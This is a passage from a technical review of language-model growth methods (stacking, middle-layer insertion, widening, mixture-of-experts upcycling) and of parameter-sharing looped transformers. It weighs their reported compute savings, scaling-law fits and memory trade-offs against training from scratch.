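| Copies of old weights | 49.1% | −0.7% |
| Learned blends of old weights | 48.6% | −15.4% |
| Zeros | 46.6% | −17.9% |
| Random numbers | −25.7% | −13.8% |

Stacking, which deepens a model by copying its existing layers, gave a 49.1% speedup, equivalent to a 33% saving in compute. The stacked model finished with a loss of 2.151, against 2.204 for the baseline, and averaged 52.8% on seven benchmarks, against 50.1%. Adding randomly initialized layers instead took about 35% more compute than training from scratch. The researchers suggest this was because the method was designed to add layers in many small steps, whereas their test added them all at once.

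In *Stacking Your Transformers*, learning the growth rule brought no advantage over plain stacking, although Wang and colleagues had found a clear one on BERT. The results disagree more sharply on width. Wang and colleagues saved 41.6% by growing BERT in width alone, while growing width with the learned operator in this test was slower than training from scratch. The set-ups differ, because *Stacking Your Transformers* used its own implementation of the method and a different type of transformer, and counted the base model's compute towards the total.

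The width result is also less certain than the depth result, because widening works best with adjustments to the noise, the optimizer state and the learning rate, and this test used simple operators. When the researchers replaced 20% of each weight in the width-copied model with random noise in a follow-up, the model improved. The table is good evidence that stacking works, but it doesn't rule out a better width operator.

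### Up to 7 billion parameters and 750 billion tokens

For the larger tests, the researchers kept the growth factor at 4 and again trained the base model on 10 billion tokens. The largest baseline had 7 billion parameters and was trained from scratch on 300 billion tokens. The stacked model reached the same loss after the equivalent of 194 billion tokens, a saving of 35%, or a speedup of 54.6%. Training the base model took less than 1% as much compute as training the baseline, so including it made almost no difference to the saving.

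The speedup was 40.8% when the 7-billion-parameter baseline had been trained on 160 billion tokens, 55.3% at 220 billion and 53.8% at 280 billion. For a 3-billion-parameter model, it was similar, at 48.6% at 180 billion tokens and 54.5% at 240 billion. In these runs, the number of tokens saved grew as training continued. The advantage also remained after instruction tuning, a short extra phase of training on examples of requests and good answers. The tuned 3-billion-parameter stacked model averaged 57.3% on the benchmarks after 290 billion tokens of pretraining, while the tuned baseline averaged 55.8% after 400 billion.

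In the hardest test, two small models of 410 million parameters, one stacked and one started from scratch, were each trained on about 750 billion tokens, or 1,800 per parameter. The speedup was 53.1% at 400 billion tokens and 31.0% at 700 billion. Between those points, the stacked model's lead grew from about 139 billion tokens to 166 billion, but the saving fell from 35% of the run to 24%.

The researchers fitted a logarithmic curve to the difference in loss between the two models and concluded that stacking would still help after 8 trillion tokens. They trained on less than a tenth of that amount, so the prediction is weak evidence. The measured part of the curve is informative enough, because it reaches the amounts of text on which developers now train small models.

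### Does the reply meet the challenge?

The reply is convincing on budget size. Kaddour and colleagues saw the loss gap nearly close within a day on one chip, but it stayed open in runs that used hundreds of times as much compute. Counting FLOP instead of time is also sound. A stacked model has the same architecture as its baseline, so a training step takes the same time in both once growth is over.

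The learning-rate problem remains, because neither the grown models nor the baselines finished their schedules. The researchers acknowledge that they set the schedules for a large number of tokens and trained until higher-priority jobs interrupted the runs.

The published settings suggest that both models followed the same learning-rate schedule. If so, their learning rates were almost equal at equal compute, and the comparison favored neither model, unlike those in the earlier papers. But nobody measured the gap between the models after the final learning-rate decay, when much of a run's improvement comes. The gap could narrow, as it did for BERT and T5.

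The 35% figure could therefore be too high or too low. Both the from-scratch run and the stacked run would have reached a lower loss at 194 billion tokens if their schedules had ended there, but only completing both runs on that schedule can show which would have improved more.

It is also unclear how well the baseline was tuned. *Stacking Your Transformers* lists one peak learning rate for each model size, and tuning that setting made a large difference in Wen and colleagues' tests. Still, the baseline doesn't look especially weak. After 100 billion tokens it averaged 50.1% on the seven benchmarks, close to the 50.5% of Pythia-1B, an open model of similar size trained on different text.

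### How small can the base model be?

A very small base model takes little compute to train, but it has to be grown by a larger factor, and the best growth factor in the researchers' tests was between 2 and 4. A 2-layer base model copied 16 times to make a 32-layer model still did much better than training from scratch. A single layer copied 32 times did worse than training from scratch. With one layer to copy, all the new layers start out identical, and the base model can't have learned to use early and late layers differently.

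The base model also needs some training. Stacking untrained layers gave about the same result as ordinary random starting weights, so the repeated arrangement is no help in itself. One billion tokens of training was enough for a clear speedup. For a growth factor of 4, the researchers fitted a formula for the best number of tokens, d, on which to train the base model:

log₁₀ d = 0.88 log₁₀ N + 163.27 / log₁₀ C − 5.74

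where N is the size of the full model and C the total compute. For a 7-billion-parameter model and 2 trillion tokens, C is 8.4 × 10²² FLOP and d comes to about 11 billion. Training the base model then takes about 0.14% of the total. The formula rests on models of only three sizes, the largest with 3 billion parameters, so it is a starting point for larger runs.

The saving is calculated differently if the developer wants the small models anyway. Suppose a company plans a family of models with 1, 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters, each trained on 20 tokens per parameter. Doubling the size also doubles the training text, so training the four models separately takes 1, 4, 16 and 64 units of compute, or 85 in all. The company could instead grow each model from the one before, and stop training it when the total compute used on the chain so far equals the compute needed to train that model from scratch.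 The whole family then takes 64 units, a saving of 25%. This works even if growth has a compute multiplier of 1, because the compute used to train each smaller model also counts towards the larger ones.

Wang and colleagues' results suggest that such a chain is feasible. They grew BERT-Large from BERT-Base with a saving of 45.2%, and from the smaller BERT-Small with a saving of 30.3%. Neither figure includes the compute used to train the starting model. However, a small model fit for release has usually been trained for much longer than is ideal for growth.

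### Growing from the middle

Results depend heavily on which layers are copied and how the copies are arranged. In *Stacking Your Transformers*, models with interleaved copies did as well as models with stacked copies at first but fell behind as training continued. When the starting model had six layers, repeating only the last three worked about as well as repeating all six, but repeating only the first three was worse than training from scratch.

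MIDAS, a method that Saunshi and colleagues introduced in 2024, gradually adds layers to the middle of a model. With a block size of 4, the developer turns an 8-layer model into a 12-layer model by copying layers 1 to 4 and inserting the copies between layers 4 and 5. The developer inserts further blocks at intervals until the model reaches its full depth. The layers' optimizer state is copied too, but the copies don't stay identical to the originals because they sit at different depths and so receive different inputs.

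In *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?*, Kapl, Angelis and colleagues (2025) reproduced MIDAS and tested a variant, LIDAS, which copies the exact middle of the network (layers 3 to 6 in the 8-layer example). They trained 360-million-parameter models on 200 billion tokens and 1.7-billion-parameter models on 400 billion tokens. The grown models took 23% less compute to train than the baseline, a speedup of 1.29 times.

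Unlike stacking, this method has its compute saving built into the training schedule. The grown models trained on as much text as the baseline, but a shallower model processed part of it. For example, if a 24-layer model grows in six stages and each stage's share of the steps is proportional to its depth, an average step runs through 17.3 layers, or 72% of the full depth. The experiment then has to show that training with less compute doesn't make the model worse.

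| Model with 1.7 billion parameters | Validation loss | Closed-book questions | Math word problems | Reasoning primitives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 1.96 | 18.6 | 13.8 | 34.8 |
| MIDAS | 1.97 | 18.5 | 16.1 | 40.9 |
| LIDAS | 1.96 | 19.1 | 18.6 | 47.3 |

Reasoning primitives are small synthetic tasks, such as keeping track of the values of several variables. These scores come from models that had finished a cooldown, the last phase of training, in which the learning rate falls, so the comparison avoids the main weakness of the stacking experiments. But it lacks a baseline trained with 23% less compute, which might have done nearly as well. By the formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted, training a model of this size on 23% less text raises the loss by only about 0.02. If MIDAS's loss really is 0.01 higher than the baseline's, its saving at equal loss is about 10% instead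 of 23%, but the losses are rounded to two decimals, which is too coarse to tell.

The reasoning gains are easier to distinguish from noise, though they vary between tests. When Kapl and colleagues trained the models further on mathematical web text, LIDAS's lead on word problems at 1.7 billion parameters fell to 1.3 points (24.6 against 23.3), while its lead on the reasoning primitives stayed at about 10 points. At 360 million parameters, MIDAS scored lower than the baseline on the primitives before this extra training and slightly higher after it. A second run of the smaller models with different random starting weights showed the same overall pattern.

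Researchers have not settled how gradually to grow a model. *Stacking Your Transformers* found that growing from 6 layers to 24 in one step beat doubling twice by 2.4 points of average accuracy after 100 billion tokens. MIDAS uses many small steps, but it also inserts new layers in the middle of the model, so the two results don't directly conflict.

### Fuller use of the late layers

Kapl and colleagues attribute the better reasoning to what the last layers do. In an ordinary deep transformer, the layers in the second half change the final prediction surprisingly little, a pattern known as the curse of depth. Developers still spend compute on these layers at every training step.

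To see how much each layer contributes, Kapl and colleagues trained a small adapter for each one that turned its output into a prediction, as if the model ended there. On one variable-tracking task, the 24-layer baseline was close to its final accuracy by layer 18, while the grown models kept improving up to the last layer. Removing late layers also hurt the grown models' performance much more than the baseline's.

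Growth seems to organize the middle of the network into repeated blocks. When Kapl and colleagues swapped neighbouring groups of four layers, the grown models lost relatively little accuracy, while the baseline lost much more. Reversing four consecutive layers hurt the grown models far more than swapping groups did, which suggests that the layers within a block have distinct roles and must run in order. The attention steps also follow the block pattern, contributing least at the start of each block and most at the end. The network behaves somewhat as if it applied one block several times, even though its layers are free to differ. This could plausibly help with problems that require repeating the same operation.

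One comparison model fits this explanation badly. Kapl and colleagues also trained a model with LN-Scaling, a change to layer normalization meant to make late layers more useful. By their measures, it used its late layers less than the baseline did. At 1.7 billion parameters, it still scored 44.4 on the reasoning primitives, ahead of both the baseline and MIDAS, though it did worse than either on word problems. A model can therefore improve on the primitives without using its depth more fully, and greater use of the late layers may explain only part of the grown models' gains.

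## When is it cheaper to train from scratch?

Stacking saved about a third of the compute in tests that started from a lightly trained base model and enlarged it only fourfold. With a larger increase in size, longer training afterwards or a more heavily trained base model, the saving can disappear, and training from scratch can even produce a better model. Whether stacking saves compute also depends on whether the total includes the compute used to train the base model.

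### How far a model can be enlarged

Mallik and colleagues looked for the largest growth factor at which growing a model still beats training it from scratch. They used GPT-2-style models of seven sizes, from 14 million to 1.2 billion parameters, with budgets of 10, 20 or 30 tokens per parameter. Every model had eight layers, so growth only made models wider.

The upper limit on the growth factor for a model with 287 million parameters was found by starting it from several smaller base models and from random weights, then comparing the losses after the same amount of compute. As the growth factor rises, the grown model's loss drops below the from-scratch loss and then climbs back to it. The limit is the factor at which the two losses meet again, beyond which it is better to start from random weights.

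The table gives this bound, which excludes the base model's compute, at five points in a run of 20 tokens per parameter. Shrink-zero-perturb is the team's own operator, and Net2Net is the older one that copies neurons. The margins are one standard deviation across resampled fits.

| Compute used (10¹⁸ FLOP) | Bound, shrink-zero-perturb | Bound, Net2Net |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 12.0 ± 0.5 | 7.6 ± 0.6 |
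| 4.0 | 7.6 ± 1.1 | 3.7 ± 0.04 |
| 6.4 | 6.0 ± 1.4 | 1.7 ± 0.2 |
| 8.7 | 4.8 ± 1.9 | 1.0 |
| 9.9 | 4.2 ± 2.2 | 1.0 |

A bound of 1 means no enlargement helps. By the end of the run, the bound for Net2Net had reached 1, while shrink-zero-perturb still helped up to about fourfold growth. The fourfold figure is uncertain because only four of the seven model sizes are small enough to serve as base models for this one. A model with 135 million parameters gave a similar final bound of 4.5, with a much smaller margin.

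A limit of this kind is unsurprising for widening. The old weights fill about half of each matrix when widening doubles the parameters, but only about a tenth when it increases them tenfold. The rest is noise, so larger increases make the starting point more like a random one. Mallik and colleagues found that models grown by large factors came to resemble models trained from scratch on several measures of their weights.

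Mallik and colleagues recommend twofold growth as the safe default for a developer who lacks the budget to find the bound. The evidence that 2 is the best factor is weaker. They fitted a parabola to the loss against the logarithm of the growth factor, and a parabola is symmetrical, so its lowest point falls at the square root of the bound. A bound of 4 therefore implies a best factor of 2, regardless of the actual losses at the factors in between. They acknowledge that they tested too few small factors to locate the minimum.

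At 1.2 billion parameters, the budget covered only two runs, one grown and one from scratch. The grown model scored higher on all six benchmarks, but on MMLU it scored 26.4% against 26.0% for the model trained from scratch, both close to the 25% expected from guessing.

None of this sets a limit for growth in depth, where the bound is probably well above 4. A stacked model consists entirely of trained layers, however many copies it contains, and even sixteenfold stacking beat training from scratch.

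### How long the run lasts afterwards

The bounds in the table fall as training continues, but that alone doesn't make training from scratch cheaper in a long run. If growth gave a model a head start worth 100 billion tokens and changed nothing else, the grown model would stay ahead indefinitely, though by a shrinking percentage. Training from scratch becomes cheaper only if the grown model also learns more slowly.

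Net2Net models seem to lose their advantage by the end of training. The last two rows of the table fall within the final decay of the learning rate, when the grown model was no longer ahead. In this experiment, the decay helped the model trained from scratch more than the grown one. The stacking experiments stopped before any such decay, so there is reason to worry that their advantage would also shrink, even though this result comes from widening and from much smaller models.

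The gains from shrink-zero-perturb faded but did not disappear. Mallik and colleagues fitted separate scaling laws to models grown roughly twofold and to models trained from scratch. They concluded that growth is most likely to be worthwhile at or below 20 tokens per parameter. Their coefficients imply that training from scratch overtakes growth at around 35 tokens per parameter for a 77-million-parameter model, and much later for larger models.

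I would not lean on the later crossovers.

The two fits give different values for the loss that no model can avoid, 1.28 for grown models and 1.40 for models trained from scratch, although both describe the same text. An error of that size would be much larger than the differences between the methods in any long training run.

The stacking experiments had the opposite result on long runs, a 24% saving after about 1,700 tokens per parameter. The two sets of experiments differ in growth direction, model design and whether the schedule finished, and no experiment has yet isolated the effect of each difference.

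### What a heavily trained base model has left to give

Liew and Kato (2025), in *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling*, measured the slower learning directly. In more than 450 runs with base models from 15 million to 1 billion parameters, they varied both the amount of text used to train the base model and the amount used afterwards. Some runs stacked or widened the base model, and others kept its size and continued training it on code or mathematics. One relation fitted all of these cases:

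L = A · D₁^(−α₁) · D₂^(−α₂ + α₃ log D₁) + E

L is the final loss, D₁ the number of tokens used to train the base model and D₂ the number used after growth. E is the loss that remains however many tokens the model is trained on, and A sets the overall scale. The factor D₁^(−α₁) means that a better-trained base model lowers the loss from the outset. The exponent −α₂ describes the ordinary fall in loss with training after growth. The term α₃ log D₁ weakens that effect, so the more tokens the base model was trained on, the less each further token helps.

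With the published coefficients for stacking (α₂ = 0.119, α₃ = 0.003, natural logarithm), the exponent for later training is 0.057 if the base model was trained on 1 billion tokens. Using ten times as much text in the later training then cuts the reducible part of the loss by 12%. If the base model was trained on 1 trillion tokens, the exponent is 0.036 and the cut is 8%. Leaving out the α₃ term nearly tripled the law's error for stacking.

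Liew and Kato also found larger gradients in models grown from heavily trained bases. They suggest that such a base sits in a steep region of the loss, where further progress is difficult. Other possible signs, such as the size of the weights, showed no clear pattern.

The law predicts that a heavily trained base model produces a worse large model in long enough runs, but Liew and Kato didn't observe this, and "saturation" doesn't refer to it. The table shows the final losses of 1-billion-parameter models that they stacked from two versions of a half-size base model.

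| Tokens after growth | Base trained on 9 billion | Base trained on 74 billion | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 148 billion | 2.1997 | 2.1913 | 0.0083 |
| 185 billion | 2.1823 | 2.1764 | 0.0060 |
| 221 billion | 2.1780 | 2.1728 | 0.0052 |
| 258 billion | 2.1659 | 2.1616 | 0.0043 |

The gap halves but never closes, and random variation between runs is about 0.001 to 0.002. Liew and Kato trained a much smaller model on roughly 2,000 tokens per parameter to look for a crossover, but the differences were smaller than the noise.

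The extra base training was still a poor use of compute. Training the half-size model on an additional 65 billion tokens took as much compute as training the grown one on 32 billion. Between the first and last rows, 32 billion more tokens after growth lowered the loss by about 0.010 on average, more than twice the advantage that the heavily trained base still had at the end. A developer who trains a base model only to grow it should therefore stop early, which agrees with the small base budgets that worked best for stacking. Judging by these runs, a heavily trained model is no worse a starting point if the developer already has one.

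The stacked 1-billion-parameter models did better than models trained from scratch in short runs for every base model tested, but according to Liew and Kato's curves, training from scratch does better in long runs. They also calculated a threshold for larger models, the number of tokens D* at which a model trained from scratch on D* tokens matches one made by training a base model on D* tokens, growing it, and training it on D* more. For a 100-billion-parameter base model doubled in size, they calculated that D* is 13 trillion tokens.

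The threshold of about 13 trillion tokens is very sensitive to α₃, which the paper gives to only one significant figure. Using 0.0032 instead of 0.0030 lowers the threshold to about 40 billion tokens. The published coefficients also predict a loss of 1.99 for the first run in the table, whose actual loss was 2.20. The direction of the effect is well supported for models of up to a billion parameters, but developers can't yet use the law to locate the threshold for a model a hundred times larger.

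### Upcycling meets training from scratch sooner

*Scaling Laws for Upcycling Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (Liew, Kato and Takase, 2025) had already reported a law of the same form for upcycling. Liew, Kato and Takase upcycled dense models of up to 1 billion parameters, mostly into models with eight experts, two of them active per token. The largest of these had about 6.8 billion parameters in total. In their law, D₁ is the number of tokens used to train the dense model, D₂ is the number used to train the mixture-of-experts model, and an additional term, B · N^(−β), accounts for the dense model's size, N.

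Upcycled models learn much more slowly from further training than mixture-of-experts models trained from scratch. For a model upcycled from a dense model trained on 74 billion tokens, the fitted exponent for later training is about 0.065, against 0.161 for one trained from scratch. Ten times as much text cuts the reducible, data-dependent part of the loss by 14% in the upcycled model and by 31% in the model trained from scratch. Liew and colleagues' intuitive explanation is that copies of a well-trained block are already close to a good solution, so they have little pressure to specialise. Adding noise to the copies, which helps when widening a dense model, brought no advantage in their preliminary tests.

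When the dense model and the upcycled model are trained on the same number of tokens, training from scratch catches up with upcycling at about 4 billion tokens for a 1-billion-parameter dense model. The formula predicts that this happens at only 1.2 billion tokens for a 7-billion-parameter model, though that is larger than any model tested. Training the dense model on more tokens delays this point because the upcycled model then starts further ahead.

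This dependence on both budgets may explain two results that seem to conflict. According to Liew and colleagues, the 2022 paper that introduced sparse upcycling found that the method kept its advantage over training from scratch until the extra training reached about 120% of the dense model's original budget. The developers of OLMoE, an open mixture-of-experts model, later found that training from scratch caught up at less than 100% of the original budget. The two teams used different models and budgets, so both results could be right.

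### Who pays for the base model?

Growth saves compute if

s · C_base + C_grown < C_scratch

where C_base is the compute used to train the base model, C_grown the compute used after growth, and C_scratch what training from scratch would need to reach the same loss. The factor s is the share of the base model's compute that the project has to bear. It is 1 if the developer trains the base model only to grow it, and 0 if the model already exists and would have existed anyway. Compute of the second kind is sunk, because no decision made now can recover it.

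The upcycling law shows how much the saving depends on s. Liew and colleagues trained a dense model with 1 billion parameters on 74 billion tokens. Suppose a developer upcycles it into a mixture-of-experts model and trains that on 10 billion more. By the fitted law, a mixture-of-experts model trained from scratch needs roughly 15 billion tokens to reach the same loss. If the compute already spent on the dense model isn't counted, upcycling saves about a third of the compute.

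If the project has to train the dense model itself, starting from that model takes more compute than training from scratch. The mixture-of-experts model uses 1.75 times as much compute per token, so training the dense model on 74 billion tokens takes as much compute as training the mixture-of-experts model on 42 billion. The total is then equivalent to 52 billion mixture-of-experts tokens, about three and a half times the 15 billion needed from scratch. At around 37 billion tokens of further training, the law predicts no saving even if the dense model's training compute is not counted.

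Liew and colleagues conclude from their fitted laws that a developer with no base model does better to train a dense or mixture-of-experts model directly than to take the two-stage route. This held at every compute budget they considered, even with compute divided optimally between the two stages.

That conclusion doesn't apply to stacking. When a dense model is grown into a larger dense model, the ratio of the base model's compute to the later run's is D₁/(g · D₂), where g is the growth factor and D₁ and D₂ are the numbers of training tokens in the two runs. In the largest stacking runs, this ratio was around 1%. Counting the base model's compute matters when the base model was trained on a lot of text relative to the later run, as would be the case for most models a developer could download today.

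Mallik and colleagues' results fall between these cases. For their 287-million-parameter model, counting the compute used to train the base model lowered the upper bound on the speedup from 5.3 to 4.0 about three-quarters of the way through the run, and from 4.6 to 1 at the end. Taken literally, the final figure means that growth saves no compute over a complete run.

The learning-rate schedule may partly explain the final collapse. A base model half the size, trained on 20 tokens per parameter, uses a quarter of the full run's compute. If the analysis subtracts that quarter from the grown model's run, it compares a grown model whose learning rate is still at its peak with a from-scratch model that has finished its decay. A fair test would give the grown model a schedule short enough to finish within the remaining compute.

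### Large grown models without a control

Several teams have grown models far larger than those in the controlled tests. FLM-101B, which a Chinese team described in 2023, grew from 16 billion parameters to 51 billion and then to 101 billion, on a budget of about $100,000. Training used about 245 billion of the 311 billion tokens at the smallest size and only about 27 billion at full size. By the 6ND estimate, this took 5.2 × 10²² FLOP, 73% less than training the full-size model on all the tokens.

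That 73% is calculated from the training schedule alone, so it would be the same if growth had worked badly. It is a saving only if the grown model is as good as a 101-billion-parameter model trained on all 311 billion tokens, and nobody trained that model. A second useful control would be a smaller model trained from scratch with the same compute. At 20 tokens per parameter, it would have about 21 billion parameters and be far cheaper to run.

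SOLAR, from the South Korean company Upstage, is a more modest enlargement. Upstage duplicated some of the layers of Mistral 7B to reach 10.7 billion parameters, then continued training. The growth factor of about 1.5 is well within any bound measured so far. But Mistral AI did not publish how much text it used to train the base model, so outsiders can't calculate the total compute. Without a 10.7-billion-parameter model trained from scratch on comparable data, they also can't tell how much of SOLAR's performance came from the added layers and how much from the original training or Upstage's further training.

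*Reversible Foundations* (Shravan, 2026) describes the most recent and most extreme example. Its family of models grew from a dense model of 1.78 billion parameters, through mixture-of-experts models of about 5 and 9 billion, to one that stores 118.67 billion. The last model has 460 experts and sends each token to 12 of them, so it uses 5.93 billion parameters per token. Its growth factor over the first model is 67 in stored parameters but only 3.3 in parameters used per token. The bounds come from dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, so we can't tell from them which count matters.

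Shravan trained each stage on a single machine with eight GPUs. At the largest size, the method keeps the experts' weights in a compressed form and trains small add-on matrices, called adapters, with 2.26 billion parameters in total. This cuts the optimizer's memory for the experts by a factor of about 45. The memory saving therefore made the project possible, but we can infer little from it about how many operations growth saves.

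Shravan calls the work an experience report rather than a controlled study, and reports losses on held-out text instead of benchmark scores. The report shows that such a model can be trained on one machine and that its loss falls, but a model trained from scratch with the same total compute might have reached a lower loss, or the same loss with far fewer stored parameters. Shravan also reports that periodically merging the adapters into the main weights worked in models below 1 billion parameters but failed at 120 billion, so results from small tests may not hold at larger scales.

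### What developers disclose

Public accounts differ on how common model growth is. Mallik and colleagues describe it as largely absent from production pipelines, while Shravan calls it an open secret that many laboratories use but few explain.

The documented cases are mostly upcycled models. Shravan lists Qwen1.5-MoE, which Alibaba's Qwen team built from a 1.8-billion-parameter dense model, GroveMoE, which started from a 30-billion-parameter model, and Nvidia's work on converting its Nemotron models. The Qwen team reported quality comparable to a 7-billion-parameter dense model at about a quarter of the training cost. That figure combines the saving from upcycling with the saving from the mixture-of-experts design, which needs less compute per token than a dense model of similar quality even when trained from scratch.

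The evidence is much thinner for the leading American developers. Shravan points to the GPT-4 technical report, where OpenAI says it predicted the model's performance from smaller training runs. But such a prediction requires only the small models' losses, so OpenAI could have fitted a curve to them and then trained GPT-4 from random weights, as Hoffmann and colleagues did with Chinchilla.

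## What does sharing parameters across layers save?

Model growth saves compute by training a smaller model for part of the run. Parameter sharing uses the same set of weights in several layers. This reduces the number of stored weights but not the arithmetic per token, because the model runs at full depth throughout training.

At 12d² weights per layer, where d is the width, a 24-layer transformer of width 2,048 has about 50 million weights in each layer and 1.21 billion in the whole stack. A looped model applies the same block of layers several times in one pass. It could store 12 layers and run them twice (a loop count of 2), and its executed depth, the number of layers each token passes through, would still be 24.

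| | 24 separate layers | 12 layers run twice |
|---|---|---|
| Stored weights | 1.21 billion | 604 million |
| Layers each token passes through | 24 | 24 |
| Training operations per token | 7.2 billion | 7.2 billion |
| Weights, gradients and optimizer state, at 16 bytes per weight | 19 GB | 10 GB |
| Attention cache for 1,000 tokens | 197 MB | 197 MB |

The formula C = 6ND would give half the true compute if N were the 604 million stored weights. In *Mixture-of-Recursions*, Bae, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained an ordinary model with 315 million parameters and a looped model with 167 million on the same 20 billion tokens. Training took the same number of operations for both models.

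### From the Universal Transformer to ALBERT

*Universal Transformers* (Dehghani, Gouws and colleagues, 2018) replaces the usual stack of layers with a single block that runs repeatedly. At each pass, the model adds a signal that marks the pass number, so the block can behave differently on the third pass than on the first. The paper also tests a version in which the number of passes varies by token. After each pass, a small unit computes a halting probability for each token. Once the running total of a token's halting probabilities crosses a threshold, the model copies that token's representation forward unchanged while it continues processing the others.

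On bAbI, a set of 20 synthetic question-answering tasks, an ordinary transformer trained on all the tasks together got 22.1% of the answers wrong. The Universal Transformer got 0.47% wrong, or 0.29% with halting. It used more passes on harder questions, averaging 2.3 when the answer depended on one fact and 3.8 when it depended on three.

The translation result is harder to interpret. The Universal Transformer scored 28.9 on English-to-German translation, against 28.0 for an ordinary transformer with the same number of parameters. But one pass through a single block with as many weights as a whole stack takes about as much arithmetic as running the stack, and the Universal Transformer runs its block repeatedly. It therefore used much more compute than the ordinary transformer. Halting made translation slightly worse, and later versions tended to drop it, according to *Universal Transformers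 Need Memory* (2026).

*ALBERT* (Lan, Chen and colleagues, 2019) applied sharing to BERT, using one layer's weights at all 12 or 24 positions. It also shrank the table that turns tokens into numbers. For each of its 30,000 vocabulary entries, BERT stores as many numbers as the model is wide, while ALBERT stores 128 and uses a small matrix to expand them to the model's width.

| Model | Parameters | Layers run | Width | Average score | Training speed |
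|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 334 million | 24 | 1,024 | 85.2 | 1.0 |
| ALBERT-large | 18 million | 24 | 1,024 | 82.4 | 1.7 |
| ALBERT-xlarge | 60 million | 24 | 2,048 | 85.5 | 0.6 |
| ALBERT-xxlarge | 235 million | 12 | 4,096 | 88.7 | 0.3 |

ALBERT-large trained 1.7 times as fast as BERT-large, measured by how quickly each model processed text. Its layers do the same arithmetic as BERT-large's, so most of the gain probably came from less communication between chips and fewer weights to update. But ALBERT-large scored 2.8 points lower after the same number of steps, so the 1.7-fold speedup isn't a compute multiplier.

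ALBERT-xxlarge beat BERT-large with fewer parameters, but it is four times as wide and, by the 12d² estimate, does about eight times as much arithmetic per token. Lan and colleagues also compared the two after similar training times, 32 hours for ALBERT-xxlarge and 34 for BERT-large, and ALBERT-xxlarge still scored higher, 88.7 to 87.2. But comparing by training time favored ALBERT-xxlarge because it used the chips more fully, performing about 2.5 times as many operations by the same estimate.

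Lan and colleagues varied parameter sharing and the size of the token table in a 12-layer model of width 768 to separate the effect of sharing from that of the smaller table.

| | Parameters | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Separate layers, full token table | 108 million | 82.3 |
| Separate layers, small token table | 89 million | 81.6 |
| Shared layers, full token table | 31 million | 79.8 |
| Shared layers, small token table | 12 million | 80.1 |

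Sharing parameters across layers removed 77 million parameters and lowered the score by 1.5 to 2.5 points. Using the smaller token table removed 19 million and had little effect on the score. With the smaller table, sharing only the attention weights did not measurably lower the score, but sharing only the feed-forward weights lowered it by 1.4 points.

### Memory, communication and room to grow

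Halving the stored weights also halves their gradients and optimizer state, so it saves several times the memory that the removed weights occupied. Chips that train copies of a model in parallel have to combine their gradients at each step, so storing fewer weights also reduces the data they exchange.

Sharing parameters across layers can save a lot of communication when the loop count is high. *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping, McLeish and colleagues, 2025) describes Huginn, a looped model with 3.5 billion parameters trained on 4,096 AMD GPUs. Huginn used about as much training compute per token as an ordinary model with 32 billion parameters, but its individual layers didn't have to be split between chips. Communication still slowed the run. On a single machine, each GPU reached 87% of its achievable speed, but in the full cluster it reached only 41% to 51%.

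Some training systems spread the weights over many chips and collect each layer's weights just before using them. Bae, Kim and colleagues point out that a looped model can collect a block once and use it for every pass.

A developer can also use the freed memory to train a larger model. In *Loop the Loopies!*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) started from the design of a 48-layer mixture-of-experts model, halved the number of stored layers and ran each one twice. Each chip could then process twice as many sequences at once, which used it more efficiently. They used this gain to train a wider model with 27 stored layers. Its layers do about 42% more arithmetic per token than those of the 48-layer model, yet a training step takes roughly the same time. In this case, sharing allowed more operations per hour, so the FLOP count rose.

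### Activations and the attention cache

Gao and colleagues attribute their extra room mainly to stored activations, the intermediate results that the backward pass needs. Sharing parameters doesn't reduce these by itself, because a shared layer receives different inputs on its first and second runs and training needs the results of both.

The saving came from checkpointing, in which the system keeps only the input to each group of operations and recomputes the rest during the backward pass. Gao and colleagues put both runs of a layer in one group, so they stored one input for every two runs. A developer could also halve the number of stored inputs without sharing parameters, by grouping ordinary layers in pairs, so it is hard to credit sharing with the whole saving.

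Huginn is an exception to the rule that sharing leaves compute unchanged. Geiping and colleagues run its repeated block 32 times on average but carry the backward pass through only the last eight runs. This limits the memory for activations and skips much of the backward computation, which is why Huginn's training compute resembles that of a 32-billion-parameter model instead of one with about 50 billion. The backward pass can skip the earlier runs because they use the same weights that the last eight train. In an ordinary model, early layers that were skipped would never learn. The gradient is only approximate, however, because it leaves out the earlier runs.

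The attention cache takes up memory when the model is used after training. For each earlier token, a transformer stores two lists per layer, called keys and values, to avoid recomputing them for every new token. A looped model normally needs a separate set for each pass. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) notes that the cache therefore grows with the loop count and that each extra loop delays the answer. In the 12-layer example, the cache becomes larger than the stored weights at about 6,000 tokens, assuming two bytes per number.

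Developers can shrink the cache by reusing entries. Bae, Kim and colleagues tested a version that stores keys and values only on the first pass and reuses them in later passes, which cuts the cache to a third when the model makes three passes. Geiping and colleagues gave Huginn a fixed number of cache slots and overwrote the oldest entries. With four slots, its score on a conversation benchmark didn't fall.

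### Opening, middle and closing layers

Most current looped models repeat only a block of middle layers and run the first and last layers once. Huginn has two opening layers, a middle block of four and two closing layers. When the middle block runs 32 times, the model stores eight layers but executes 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132. In the 24-layer example, a model with this layout might have two opening layers, ten middle layers run twice and two closing layers. It would then store 14 layers instead of 12.

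The layout shares only the middle layers because, in ordinary transformers, these are more alike and partly interchangeable, while the first layers turn word fragments into concepts and the last ones prepare the prediction. *Tying the Loop* (Jaggi, 2026) tested this with a 32-layer mixture-of-experts model. Reusing two layers' weights throughout the stack raised the loss by 0.218. Leaving two layers unshared at each end reduced the penalty to 0.121, but it also nearly doubled the stored parameters, from 65 to 121 million, which must explain some of the improvement.

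Gao and colleagues are an exception because they run every layer twice in a row (1 1 2 2 3 3) instead of repeating a block of layers (1 2 3 1 2 3). In their 6-billion-parameter model, running each layer twice in a row did slightly worse at first but better after about 1.2 trillion tokens, so a short test would have favored repeating the block.

### Why repeated blocks become unstable

In a new model with separate layers, the updates that the layers add to a token's list of numbers partly cancel, so 16 updates of size 1 total about 4, the square root of 16. A repeated layer tends to add updates in a similar direction, so their total can approach 16. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Loop-μP*, therefore divide each update by the loop count. With this scaling, the learning rate tuned on their smallest model remained the best for up to 8 loops and up to 384 executed layers. Dividing by the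 square root of the loop count, as if the loops were separate layers, gave a higher loss and changed the best learning rate.

The numbers carried from one pass to the next can also grow. Prairie, Novack and colleagues (2026), in *Parcae*, write a pass as

h_new = A h + B e + R(h, e)

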